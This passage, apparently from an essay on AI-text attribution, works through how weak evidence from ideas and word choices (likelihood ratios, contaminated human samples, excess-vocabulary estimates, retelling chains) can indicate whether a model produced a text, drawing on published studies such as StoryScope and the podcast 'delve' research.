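Mentioning a river in a metaphor about time is weak evidence of which model someone used. In the 750 metaphors, 50 from each of 15 models, the share of a model's responses that mentioned a river averaged 80.5%. If all 15 models are equally likely at first, each has a probability of 6.7%. After someone mentions a river, a model's probability becomes its own river share divided by the sum of all 15 shares. No share can exceed 1, so that probability is at most 1/(15 × 0.805), or 8.3%, even for a model that mentions a river every time.

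A rarer metaphor can be better evidence of which model someone used. Thirty-one of the 750 responses compared time to a train, and all 31 listed several metaphors. Only five of the 15 models gave such lists, and none of the five was from OpenAI. If someone took the train metaphor from one of these 15 models, that model probably wasn't one of OpenAI's. But if it's unclear whether they used a model at all, the metaphor may not help, because it could be just as common among people.

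## How people's own ideas shift once they use models

The human share is supposed to come from people who answered without help. That was easy to arrange before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Now someone in a human sample may secretly ask a chatbot, or repeat an idea that a friend got from one.

Suppose a fraction *e* of the supposedly unaided answers come from models, directly or through other people, and that these answers contain idea *y* as often as the model's own answers do. The measured human share is then

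H′(*y*) = (1 − *e*) H(*y*) + *e* M(*y*).

Dividing M(*y*) by this gives the measured likelihood ratio:

L′(*y*) = L(*y*) / ((1 − *e*) + *e* L(*y*)).

The measured human share can't be lower than *e* M(*y*), so the measured ratio can't exceed 1/*e*. If 5% of the sample is contaminated, the limit is 20, even for an idea that no unaided person has had.

The table applies the formula to the invented library suggestions from earlier.

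| Suggestion | Ratio in a clean sample | Ratio if *e* = 0.05 | Ratio if *e* = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lend tools as well as books | 100 | 17 | 4.8 |
| Open for longer | 2 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Pay people to borrow | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Provide free parking | 0.05 | 0.052 | 0.062 |

With 5% contamination, the measured human share for lending tools rises from 0.2% to about 1.2%, nearly all of it from the chatbot. Again with a 20% prior, the probability that a model was the source falls from 96% to 81%. Longer opening hours lose almost no diagnostic value, because so many students were already suggesting them. The strongest markers of a model therefore lose the most, though they keep their rank as long as *e* is the same for every idea. An idea that spreads unusually well from person to person could lose more.

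Whether the lower ratio is a mistake depends on how the chatbot's answers got into the sample. If some students cheated on the survey, unaided students still suggest lending tools only 0.2% of the time, and 17 is an underestimate. A researcher who knew *e* could recover the true ratio with

L = (1 − *e*) L′ / (1 − *e* L′),

but the correction is very sensitive. A measured ratio of 16.8 gives a true ratio of 100 if *e* is 5%, but 49 if *e* is 4% and about 210 if it is 5.5%.

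If the students had instead heard about tool lending from friends who use chatbots, more students really would now suggest it without consulting one. In that case, 17 is the right ratio for judging whether a particular student used a chatbot. The idea may still have started with a model, but a student who heard it from friends could truthfully deny using one.

### How clean is a human sample?

Researchers can try to keep chatbots out of a human sample, but they can't easily tell how well they have succeeded. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) asked online participants to write metaphors, some of them working without AI. The software ended a session if the participant switched browser tabs twice. This happened 24 times in the group without AI, for which the researchers planned 200 writers, but also 23 and 18 times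 in two similar groups that got AI suggestions. Many of the people who switched tabs were therefore probably not looking for a chatbot.

In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) made it difficult for participants to copy from chatbots. They kept the browser in full-screen mode, blocked pasting from other windows and discarded sessions in which people wrote with suspiciously few pauses and corrections. These measures can't remove what participants picked up from chatbots before the experiment, which was already a concern by 2023. In *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation* (Anderson, Shah and Kreminski, 2024), 24 of the 33 participants said they used language models every day or every week.

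### What people do with a chatbot's suggestions

One of the first experiments after ChatGPT's release, Doshi and Hauser's (2024) *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, had 293 people write eight-sentence stories. Some wrote alone, while others could ask GPT-4 for one story idea or for up to five. Readers found the stories from the five-idea group 8% more novel than those written alone. But access to AI ideas also made stories more similar to others in their group, by 0.87 points with one idea and 0.72 with up to five. These increases are modest, since the unaided stories' similarity scores spanned 8.1 points.

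Anderson and colleagues tested whether using ChatGPT makes each person's own ideas more alike or makes different people's ideas more alike. Participants suggested improvements to toys and imagined the consequences of impossible events, such as gravity becoming very weak. They used ChatGPT for half the tasks and Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards with prompts such as "Turn it upside down", for the rest. Ideas were on average 0.24 from the centre of the whole group's ideas with ChatGPT and 0.28 with the cards. The spread of each person's own ideas was about the same with either. ChatGPT seems to have given different people similar suggestions without narrowing the range of each person's ideas, although with 33 participants the group difference was only just statistically significant.

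A much larger experiment found the opposite effect on diversity. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2024) collected 3,414 creative uses for everyday objects from 844 volunteers. Before answering, each volunteer saw example ideas either from earlier participants only or partly from ChatGPT. Groups that saw many AI examples produced more varied, but not more creative, ideas than groups that saw only human ones.

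The comparison group probably explains the difference. In the all-human groups, each person saw the latest ideas from the people before them, and the ideas grew more alike as the experiment went on. The AI examples seem to have interrupted this convergence. People working alone might well have produced more varied ideas than either group. The same convergence can happen in a classroom without a chatbot. If students discuss the library question before an exam, more of them will give whatever answer someone suggested in the discussion.

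These experiments used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are old models, but later work has mostly confirmed that AI help makes different people's work more alike. De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 19 studies and found a small effect. Their conference paper, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an effect of 0.334 standard deviations. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen AI-assisted piece has about a 59% chance of being more similar to its group than a randomly chosen unaided piece is to its own group. The effect was stronger for problems with specific constraints than for open-ended exercises. Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, gives improving public transport as an example of a constrained problem, and the library question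 is similar.

What people stand to gain also affects how much they take from a chatbot. Jo and Raghavan gave some participants access to GPT-5 mini while they wrote short stories (200 people) or sales pitches for a camera (400 people). Most of those with access asked for at least one complete draft, and these drafts were very similar. Many of the stories began with "I woke up". But people edited the drafts or asked for changes, which restored much of the lost variety. Participants who could win a bonus for originality copied less AI text than those rewarded for quality. Their work was also more varied, though this difference was statistically significant only for the pitches, and it was still less varied than the work of people who wrote without the model.

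Selective use of this kind weakens an assumption behind the likelihood ratio, that people who consult a chatbot pass on whatever it gives them. Suppose they do so only a fraction *a* of the time and otherwise offer an idea of their own. The ratio for whether someone consulted a chatbot is then

*a* L(*y*) + (1 − *a*).

If *a* is one half, the ratio for lending tools falls from 100 to about 50, which is still strong evidence. The evidence from free parking weakens much more. Its ratio rises from 0.05 to 0.525, so the odds it gives against a chatbot drop from 20 to 1 to less than 2 to 1, because a student who suggests free parking may have read the chatbot's answer and ignored it. Selective use therefore mainly weakens the signs of an unaided person, unlike contaminated samples, which mainly weaken the signs of a model.

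### Help with wording only

Dong and Yakura tested help with ideas separately from help with wording. Their 644 writers completed sentences of the form "It feels like … This is because …" about experiences such as a boring class or a messy room. One group worked alone. A second group first saw five metaphors with explanations from GPT-4o. A third group wrote their own metaphors, and GPT-4o then suggested explanations.

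Writers who received AI metaphors produced more similar metaphors than those who worked alone. Among writers who had AI help only with the explanations, the metaphors were not detectably more or less similar than in the unaided group. But when the researchers measured the metaphors and explanations together, the writing in both AI groups was more similar than in the unaided group. Help with the explanations had made people's expression more similar while their ideas stayed varied.

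The third group chose their metaphors before seeing any suggestions, so the design almost guaranteed the result for ideas. The result is still useful for attribution. Someone who settles on an idea before using a chatbot will produce text that looks like a model's, but the central idea will be their own and should occur about as often as among unaided people. Including that person's metaphor in a human sample would do little harm, but including their explanation would contaminate it.

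The experiment also shows how much a human share depends on who is in the sample. Without AI, non-native English speakers produced more varied metaphors than native speakers. With AI metaphors, the researchers could no longer detect a difference between the two groups.

### After people stop using the chatbot

A supervised room without internet access would be enough to produce a sample free of a chatbot's influence if that influence ended with the conversation. Several experiments have tested whether it does by taking the AI away. In *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs*, Kumar, Jordan and colleagues (2024) asked 460 people for unusual uses for three objects in turn. Some saw a list of GPT-4o's ideas for each object, some saw GPT-4o's general strategies for finding ideas, and others had no help. After playing the video game Snake for a minute, everyone worked on a new object without help.

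People who had seen the strategies later produced less original ideas than those who had never had help, and each person's ideas were also more alike. People who had seen lists of ideas did not differ significantly from the unaided group. But the last object was new, and a clever idea for using a tyre may not work for a pair of trousers. The test could therefore show whether people had kept a way of thinking, but it was poorly suited to showing whether they had kept particular ideas.

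There is some evidence that the effect lasts after people stop using a model. *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024) followed 61 students, some of whom used ChatGPT for creative tasks over five days. When these students worked without it on the seventh day and again after a month, their creativity was back to its earlier level, but their ideas were still more alike. De Rooij and Biskjaer also found signs of a lasting effect when they combined such studies, though Dolan notes that this part of their analysis rests on only a few studies.

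None of these experiments measures how often people later repeat a specific idea they got from a model, which an investigator would need to know to estimate *e*. A researcher could measure this by showing some people a chatbot's answer to the library question, then asking everyone the same question a month later and comparing how many in each group suggest lending tools.

### Words that moved from chatbots into speech

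The best evidence that people absorb anything from models on a large scale concerns words. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024, with data now running to April 2026), Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues identified words typical of ChatGPT by having GPT models edit human texts and counting which words became more common. They then looked for these words in 824,634 podcast episodes that software had classified as unscripted conversation, where speakers can't paste in a chatbot's text.

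The researchers estimated how often people would have used a word without ChatGPT by combining usage data for other words that had followed a similar trend before its release and that ChatGPT neither favoured nor avoided. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in about 44% more science and technology episodes than estimated. Of the 36 words ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common. The researchers found no such rise when they repeated the calculation for 28 earlier dates.

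A 44% increase in human use lowers a word's likelihood ratio by nearly a third if the model's use stays the same. But the use of "delve" peaked around the middle of 2024 and then fell below the level expected without ChatGPT, by 15% in science and technology podcasts and by 35% in a general sample. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" remained more common than expected. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (Geng and Trotta, 2025) reports a similar split in scientific abstracts. "Delve" became rarer soon after people pointed it out as a ChatGPT word in early 2024, while "significant", which ChatGPT also favours, became more common.

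People may have caused the fall by avoiding a word that made them sound like a chatbot, but OpenAI's newer models also used "delve" less. The change in the models could explain a return to normal, but it less easily explains a drop below normal. Yakura and colleagues found that words ChatGPT avoids did not generally become rarer in speech, so at least some speakers were probably avoiding "delve" on purpose.

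The researchers also tested whether a short conversation can change someone's vocabulary. In an experiment with 496 people, a chatbot played a picture-guessing game using one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 people had noticed anything about the chatbot's choice of words.

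This is good evidence that people can pick up a model's words without knowing it, but only weak evidence about ideas. "Mug" and "cup" were interchangeable in the game, and someone who "delves into" a budget may reach the same conclusion as someone who looks into it. Words also have far more chances to spread. A chatbot can use "meticulous" in answers on almost any subject, but it will suggest lending tools mainly to people who ask about libraries. However, people usually have more reason to repeat a useful idea than a synonym.

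Even for words, the cause of the rise is not fully settled. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025), another study of unscripted speech, leaves open whether the increase reflects people's use of the tools or a change in their own language. Yakura and colleagues have stronger evidence for a change in people's language, but they do not settle whether ways of thinking spread the same way.

Ideas may also be harder to avoid than words once people know that chatbots favour them. A speaker can replace "delve" with "explore" and still make the same point. A student who rejects a chatbot's best suggestion has to think of another one, and if the question has only one right answer, there is no good replacement. People who learn what chatbots favour would therefore probably give up a favourite metaphor more readily than a correct proof.

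### Using answers from before ChatGPT

One remedy is to take human shares from answers written before late 2022. Exam scripts, surveys and essays from that time contain almost no chatbot text, so *e* is close to zero. Ashkinaze and colleagues did something similar on a small scale by starting each chain of examples with human ideas from an existing dataset. Participants in the all-human groups then saw only those ideas and one another's.

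Old samples are useless for questions nobody was asking at the time. They also miss ordinary changes in what people think about. In the podcasts, "pandemic", "vaccine" and "mask" surged in 2020 and 2021 and then declined, while "gpu" and "python" became more common between 2022 and 2024 as machine learning grew. A sample from 2021 would be a poor guide to how often people mention these words today.

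Suppose 0.2% of students suggested lending tools in 2021, but many towns have since opened tool libraries, and 2% of students now think of it without a model. If a current chatbot suggests it 20% of the time, the old sample gives a ratio of 100, but the correct ratio is 10. With a prior of 20%, the teacher would put the probability of a model source at 96% when it should be 71%. Newer models make this error more likely because their training data include recent news about tool libraries. Any idea that became popular after 2021 can be mistaken for a peculiarity of the model.

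Contamination in a recent sample pulls ratios towards 1, so a teacher who uses one will miss some chatbot users but is less likely to accuse an innocent student. An old sample can err either way, and when an idea has since become more popular for reasons unrelated to chatbots, the error counts against students who had no help. A recent sample collected under supervision therefore seems safer for accusations against individuals, even if some contamination remains.

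Having both samples helps, but a difference between them could have several causes. If the share of students who suggest lending tools rose from 0.2% to 1.2%, either chatbots or the new tool libraries could be responsible. A researcher could use the podcast study's method and check whether comparable ideas that chatbots rarely give also became more common. If they did not, chatbots would be a more likely cause. Comparable ideas would be hard to find, though, because the opening of tool libraries would affect suggestions of tool lending and not the others.

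### Markers with two dates

Model shares go out of date too. Yakura and colleagues could track "delve" so clearly partly because GPT-3.5 dominated the market for about 18 months. Since then people have spread across many models, and each new version may write differently. In the researchers' editing tests, later GPT versions removed "delve" so often that the edited texts contained it less than the human originals. The word would therefore have a likelihood ratio below 1 for editing by one of those versions, making it slight evidence of unedited human writing.

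Someone who combined GPT-3.5's use of "delve" with a human sample from 2026 would reach the opposite conclusion, and with more confidence than before, because people now say "delve" less. The model share and the human share should both come from about the time the author wrote the text. For an essay from March 2024, that means sampling the chatbots students used that spring and what unaided students wrote then. Developers eventually withdraw old models, so estimating the model share may depend on whether someone saved enough of the model's answers while it was available.

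## How weak evidence adds up over many ideas

An essay usually contains several ideas, and a teacher may learn a lot from them together even if each one is weak evidence. Suppose a student answers ten questions about running a household, and a model is 1.6 times as likely as an unaided person to give each answer. One such answer raises a 20% prior probability of a model source to 29%. If the answers are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply to about 110 (1.6 to the tenth power), and the ten answers together raise the probability from 20% to 96%.

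### Bits of evidence

Multiplying ratios is the same as adding their logarithms. With base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit. Each bit doubles the odds, so a bit is about 3 of Turing's decibans, and a ratio of 100 is about 6.6 bits. For independent ideas *y*₁ to *y*ₙ,

log₂ L(*y*₁, …, *y*ₙ) = log₂ L(*y*₁) + … + log₂ L(*y*ₙ).

A model doesn't always give its favourite answer, and its other answers may count against it. The average evidence per answer is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from people,

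D(M‖H) = Σ M(*y*) × log₂[M(*y*)/H(*y*)].

In plain words, it is how strongly one of the model's own answers suggests, on average, that the model gave it.

In the food-waste example, people gave the four ideas 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time. A hundred answers from the sharpened model would typically provide this much evidence for a model:

| Idea | Model answers | Bits per answer | Total bits |
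|---|---|---|---|
| Plan meals | 64 | +0.68 | +43.4 |
| Freeze leftovers | 27 | −0.15 | −4.1 |
| Buy smaller amounts | 8 | −1.32 | −10.6 |
| Share with neighbours | 1 | −3.32 | −3.3 |

The total is 25.4 bits, or about 0.25 bits per answer. If other questions had shares like these, a text would need about 26 independent answers, on average, to reach 100 to 1. Planning meals, the model's most typical idea, is the only idea that counts as evidence for a model, and all the others count against it.

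The combined ratio for a model's 26 answers still depends a good deal on luck, and could easily be as low as 8 or as high as 1,100. Evidence for a person builds up faster, at 0.37 bits per unaided answer, so about 18 answers are enough for a ratio of 100 to 1 in favor of a person.

Real ideas can be more informative than these invented ones. Chen and colleagues compared research ideas using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each source with the average of the two. If a person and a model are equally likely sources at first, the divergence is the average number of bits by which an idea's label reduces uncertainty about its source. A reduction of 1 bit would remove that uncertainty completely. The food-waste example scores 0.07. The research motivations scored between 0.13 and 0.26, depending on the model, and the methods between 0.07 and 0.19.

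### Ideas that come in groups

Ideas are independent in the required sense if, once we know the source, learning one of them doesn't help us predict the others. That is rarely true of ideas in the same text. For two ideas, the correct calculation is

L(*y*₁, *y*₂) = [M(*y*₁)/H(*y*₁)] × [M(*y*₂ | *y*₁)/H(*y*₂ | *y*₁)],

where M(*y*₂ | *y*₁) is how often the model gives the second idea when it has already given the first.

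Among the research ideas, DeepSeek-V4-Flash proposed to bridge separate fields 4.3 times as often as people did, and used a method that unifies separate lines of work 4.4 times as often. These choices tend to occur together, because anyone who thinks two fields need connecting will naturally propose a method that connects them. Multiplying the ratios, which gives 19, therefore overstates the evidence. If every unifying method, human or model, served a bridging motivation, seeing both would give a ratio of 4.4, the same as seeing the method alone.

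One person's ideas are also not independent, because they draw on the same background. Suppose one in ten unaided people has read what the model has read and produces every combination of ideas as often as the model does. Unaided people as a group will then produce any combination at least a tenth as often as the model, so the likelihood ratio can never exceed 10, however long the text. An investigator who calculated a ratio for each idea from the whole population and multiplied them would miss this limit, and could report odds of thousands to one against an innocent specialist.

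Ideas from one conversation are related because they share a prompt. If a user mentions running a café, all of the chatbot's suggestions will be about cafés. An investigator who doesn't know about the café may misjudge every model share in the same direction, and these errors add up along with the evidence.

Mixed authorship weakens the evidence further. If someone takes each food-waste answer from the model with probability one half and otherwise thinks of their own, the average evidence per answer falls from 0.25 bits to 0.056. Reaching 100 to 1 would then take about 118 independent answers instead of 26.

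### Telling stories apart by their plots

*StoryScope*, by Russell and colleagues, compares human and AI fiction and measures how much evidence many small differences provide together. Its 10,272 human stories came from Books3, a large collection of e-books. For each story, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a prompt that could have led to it. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 then each wrote a story from that prompt.

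To find out where the stories differed, the researchers had GPT-5.1 compare outlines of 600 of them and propose questions with fixed answers, such as whether the narrator comments on the theme. Gemini 3 Flash then answered 304 such questions for each story. The researchers dropped the 47 questions that depended on style and trained a classifier of many small decision trees on the answers to the other 257. Its score of 93.2% at telling human from AI, mentioned earlier, was for stories it had not seen in training.

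Most of the individual differences are modest:

| Narrative choice | AI stories | Human stories | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conveys emotion mainly through the body | 81% | 38% | 2.1 |
| Uses dialogue for philosophical debate | 59% | 34% | 1.7 |
| Narrator comments on the theme | 77% | 52% | 1.5 |
| Protagonist's choices resolve the plot | 69% | 46% | 1.5 |
| Has no subplots | 79% | 57% | 1.4 |
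| Mainly names emotions outright | 8% | 29% | 0.3 |

With only the 30 features that separated human from AI stories most reliably, the score was still 84.8%.

These results suggest that a model's ordinary outputs also carry a signal. Most AI stories make the first five choices in the table, and so do many human stories, but together such choices are usually enough to identify the source. Russell and colleagues measured how far each story's combination of features lay from its nearest neighbours. About 25% of the human stories were among the most unusual tenth, compared with 7% of the AI stories, so a human story was about 3.5 times as likely to be that unusual.

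The features were far from independent. The researchers sorted them into nine groups, such as plot, setting and characters. The classifier scored 80.2% using only the character features, the best group, but removing them from the full set lowered the score by only 1.2 points. Linear plots, tight cause and effect, and explicit themes tend to occur together, so the other groups contained much of the same information. The classifier could account for this overlap because it learned from whole stories, but multiplying the ratios in the table would ignore it.

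A score of 93.2% is also weaker evidence than it sounds. If the classifier is equally accurate on both kinds of story, it labels 93.2% of AI stories and 6.8% of human stories as AI. An AI label then has a likelihood ratio of about 14, which raises a 20% prior probability of AI authorship to 77%.

The stories averaged about 4,750 words, so each offered hundreds of choices to examine, far more than a short opinion piece does. Differences in length did not explain the score, which was the same when the researchers compared human and AI stories of similar length.

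The source of the premises may matter more, because every AI story borrowed its premise from a human one, so the test can't show whether models' own premises would reveal them. The researchers also asked for each story's "essence / theme / style" in their instructions for writing the prompts. A model that has just read the theme may be more inclined to spell it out, and the human authors had no such prompt. The human stories also include work by Poe and Dickens, so some of the differences may separate old fiction from new. All the human stories were published, and an amateur's unaided story might look more like a model's.

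Models also extracted the features. Two people checked 240 of Gemini's answers, covering 12 stories, and agreed with Gemini at least as well as with each other. But Gemini read the full text, so AI-sounding prose could have influenced its answers about plot. The researchers tested this indirectly by having Gemini remove clichés, purple prose and similar habits from 278 of its own stories. The classifier's score fell only from 95.5% to 93.9%, so wording probably explains little of the result.

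### Which model wrote it?

The classifier scored 68.4% at identifying which of the six sources wrote a story. It did best on human stories, followed by Claude's and GPT's, and often confused Gemini, DeepSeek and Kimi. With only the 30 features that best separated AI from human stories, the score was 46.5%, because the researchers had chosen those features for being similar across models. Adding features on which one source stood out raised the score to 63.4%. For example, gossip drives the plot in 64% of GPT's stories, compared with 44% to 55% of the other sources'.

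Ordinary chatbot answers are much easier to trace to a model, at least in their original wording. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each and tested it on 1,000 more. It identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

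Much of this accuracy came from word choice and layout. A classifier still scored 88.9% when the researchers shuffled the words in each answer. It scored 73.1% when they replaced all the text with a placeholder and kept only formatting such as headings, bold type and bullet points. It scored about 50% from the first token alone.

Sun and colleagues then had GPT-4o mini rewrite the answers, and trained new classifiers on the rewritten versions. To compare the scores as evidence, we assume that each classifier's errors are spread evenly over the four wrong models. The ratio then shows how much a verdict favours the named model over any one of the others.

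| Version of the answers | Accuracy | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% | 134 |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% | 45 |
| Paraphrased | 91.4% | 43 |
| Summarised in one paragraph | 58.1% | 5.5 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that the models can be told apart by meaning as well as wording. That seems right, but meaning includes more than ideas. A paraphrase also keeps the order of the points, the number of examples and the level of detail. When the researchers asked a model to describe the differences, it called ChatGPT's answers detailed and Claude's concise. Answers that differ in this way could still recommend the same thing.

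A one-paragraph summary removes most of these habits, so 58.1% is probably closer to how well a classifier can do from the ideas alone. The measurement is imperfect because a summary can preserve a model's emphasis and drop distinctive ideas. A better test would reduce each answer to a list of its recommendations, in fixed wording, and train a classifier on the lists. *StoryScope* does something similar for fiction, and there too a classifier that used the original text did far better, at 99.8%, than one that used only narrative choices.

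A model's habits can also pass to other models. Sun and colleagues trained two different base models on the same ChatGPT conversations, and the accuracy of telling their answers apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing would give 50%. A classifier can only identify models it was trained on. When they left Grok out of the classifier's training data, it attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT.

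### Estimating a share without identifying any text

Weak evidence can also add up across many texts. In *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024) borrowed a method from studies of excess deaths during Covid. They projected each word's use in 2024 from its 2021 and 2022 trend, then compared the projection with actual use in biomedical abstracts. "Potential" appeared in 4.5 percentage points more abstracts than expected. If models caused the increase, they must have processed at least 4.5% of the abstracts. Counting abstracts that contained any of 222 rarer words raised this minimum to 11%. In the published version, *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2025), the minimum is 13.5%.

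Those figures are minimums because many processed abstracts contain none of the words, and others would have contained them anyway. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, correct for this by rearranging the formula for a contaminated human sample. If a share *q* of the texts contains a word, the fraction that models helped to write is

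*e* = (*q* − H)/(M − H).

In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, and the earlier trend predicted 33%. Nobody knows M, the share of model-assisted abstracts that contain "these", but it can't exceed 1. So *e*, the share of abstracts that are model-assisted, must be at least (0.50 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33), or about 25%.

Finding "these" in one abstract is weak evidence that a model wrote it. People use the word in a third of their abstracts, so its likelihood ratio is at most 3. But in a collection of 100,000 abstracts, chance shifts the share containing the word by only about 0.2 percentage points, so an increase of 17 points is far too large to be an accident.

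Holzwarth and colleagues combined many marker words so that nearly every model-assisted text would contain at least one. This brings M close to 1 and the minimum close to the true share. They estimate that by December 2025, 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers in a large biomedical archive showed signs of a model's help. In simulations with a known true share, the method was accurate to within 2 percentage points.

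The simulations assumed the human share was known, but the real estimate relies on a trend that ended in 2022. The estimate is too high if people have started to copy models' words and too low if they avoid them. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) describes a useful check, applying the method to abstracts from 2022. Almost none of those involved ChatGPT, so any excess is a false alarm. The check can't show whether the trend still held three years later.

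### From excess words to excess ideas

The 89% estimate includes authors who only wanted help with their English. In 2025, the estimate was 85% for papers from South Korea and 28% for papers from the UK, which fits that explanation. The estimate doesn't show how many authors took an idea from a model.

The formula would work equally well for ideas, but human shares of ideas are harder to predict. Kobak and colleagues found that the excess words of the pandemic years were almost all content words, such as "respiratory", while those of 2024 were almost all style words, such as "intricate". No world event would make scientists write "intricate" more often, so models are the most likely cause. Ideas, however, are content, and people often change their minds about content.

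Leppänen, Aunimo and colleagues (2025), in *How Large Language Models Are Changing MOOC Essay Answers*, came close to testing ideas directly. They examined 56,878 student essays from an online course on AI ethics whose questions had stayed the same since 2020. "Delve" and "foster" were about ten times as common in essays written at least a year after ChatGPT's release as in those from before it. Some content words also became more common, with "transparency" appearing 4.4 times as often and "accountability" 3 times as often. But when the researchers used software to sort the essays for two open-ended questions by theme, they found no meaningful change.

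The rise of "accountability" could mean that students were handing in a chatbot's ideas, or that ChatGPT had changed public debate about AI. The researchers say their data can't separate these causes. A course on almost any other subject would have been a better test. The lack of change in themes is also weak evidence, because software that identifies themes can tell that an essay is about bias but not what it argues.

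Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, found a similar contrast in 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. Trends in the frequency of more than a thousand words changed after 2022, but the variety of topics showed no comparable break. Topic variety was flat in physics and mathematics, and in computer science it had been falling since well before ChatGPT. In biomedicine it seemed to fall faster after 2022, but no longer did once the researchers removed 105 stock phrases from standard sections such as licences and author contributions.

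Their measure compares the terms in randomly chosen papers, which have little vocabulary in common to begin with. If models led both a cancer researcher and an ecologist to propose connecting two fields, their papers would still share few terms. The measure could therefore miss a large increase in bridge ideas.

How people use models also matters. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), essays by people who used a model only to look things up covered about the same range of meanings as essays by people without one. Models that revised essays shifted them in a common direction. An estimate for a whole collection needs a consistent shift like this, because shifts in random directions would largely cancel out.

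The kinds of research idea that Chen and colleagues counted would be a good place to start. Suppose that 12% of papers would have bridge motivations without models, that models give such motivations 50% of the time, and that a future survey finds them in 20% of papers. Then *e*, the share of papers that took their motivation from a model, is 0.08/0.38, or about 21%. If bridge motivations would have risen to 15% anyway, the estimate drops to 14%. To decide between these estimates, a researcher would have to label papers from well before ChatGPT and see whether bridge motivations were already becoming more common.

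Even with an accurate estimate, the researcher could not tell which papers' ideas came from models. If the true figure is 21%, models supplied about half of the bridge motivations, so attributing any one of those papers' ideas to a model would be correct only about half the time.

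## What retelling does to the evidence

The likelihood ratios so far apply to an idea as its source first stated it. But a teacher may read the idea in an essay by a student who heard it from a flatmate, who got it from a chatbot. Each retelling makes it harder for the teacher to work out whether the idea began with a model or an unaided person.

### A simple model of a chain

Suppose an idea survives each retelling with probability *s*. Otherwise the teller forgets it and says whatever they would have said unaided, which amounts to a draw from the human shares. After *k* retellings the original idea is still there with probability *s*^*k*, so a chain that began with a model gives idea *y* with probability

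*s*^*k* × M(*y*) + (1 − *s*^*k*) × H(*y*).

A chain that began with an unaided person still gives it with probability H(*y*), because swapping one draw from the human shares for another leaves the shares as they were. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the ratio after *k* retellings:

Lₖ(*y*) = 1 + *s*^*k* × (L(*y*) − 1).

If *s* is 0.7, the original idea survives five retellings about 17% of the time. The table applies this to the invented library suggestions, again with a 20% prior.

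| Suggestion | Original ratio | After one retelling | After five | Probability of a model source after five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lend tools as well as books | 100 | 70 | 18 | 82% |
| Open for longer | 2 | 1.7 | 1.17 | 23% |
| Pay people to borrow | 1 | 1 | 1 | 20% |
| Provide free parking | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.84 | 17% |

After five retellings, lending tools is still good evidence that a suggestion came from a model, but longer opening hours are almost no evidence. The order of the suggestions hasn't changed, and the chatbot's really odd suggestion, paying people to borrow, is as uninformative as it was at the start.

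Evidence of a person weakens much sooner, just as it does when people ignore a chatbot's answer and offer their own idea. (Setting *a* = *s*^*k* in this formula gives the earlier one for that case.) After a single retelling, the odds that free parking gives against a chatbot fall from 20 to 1 to about 3 to 1.

### Why retelling can't add evidence

Real tellers distort ideas in more complicated ways, but the data processing inequality, a result from information theory, covers all of them. If what people pass on depends only on what they heard, not on where it came from, retelling can preserve or lose information about the source but can't add any.

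The condition matters because someone who says "ChatGPT suggested this" adds information about a conclusion's origin. People who distrust chatbots and quietly leave out whatever they got from one also add information, though less obviously.

The inequality also concerns the average over all ideas, so retelling can make a particular idea better evidence. This can happen when people remember a distinctive idea as an ordinary one. Suppose 1% of the chatbot's answers and 1% of the students' are the vague suggestion that libraries should lend more than books, a ratio of 1. If everyone who hears about lending tools remembers only the vague version, that version will make up 21% of retold chatbot answers and 1.2% of retold student answers, and its ratio will rise to 17.5.

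Despite this gain, the evidence that the two suggestions together contribute to an average chatbot answer falls from 1.33 bits to 0.87, because the tool-lending idea, with its ratio of 100, has disappeared. The vague idea also can't have a higher ratio than the original. A retold idea's ratio is always a weighted average of the ratios of the ideas that could have turned into it, so it can't exceed the highest of them.

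### How strange ideas become ordinary

The simple model assumes that all ideas survive equally well. In the 1910s, the Cambridge psychologist Frederic Bartlett began testing what people remember, and he reported the results in *Remembering* (1932). *Qualitative Experiments in Psychology* (Wagoner, 2015) describes the experiments in detail. In one of them, a participant read a text and wrote it out from memory 15 to 30 minutes later. The next participant read that version and did the same, as in the game of telephone.

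Bartlett's best-known text was a Native American story, "War of the Ghosts", in which a young man joins a war party of ghosts, comes home wounded and dies after "something black" comes out of his mouth. In one chain of retellings, this became a black thing that rushed out, then a soul that fled black from his mouth, then a spirit leaving the world, and in the final version the man just died. Each teller had made the event slightly easier for an English reader to accept.

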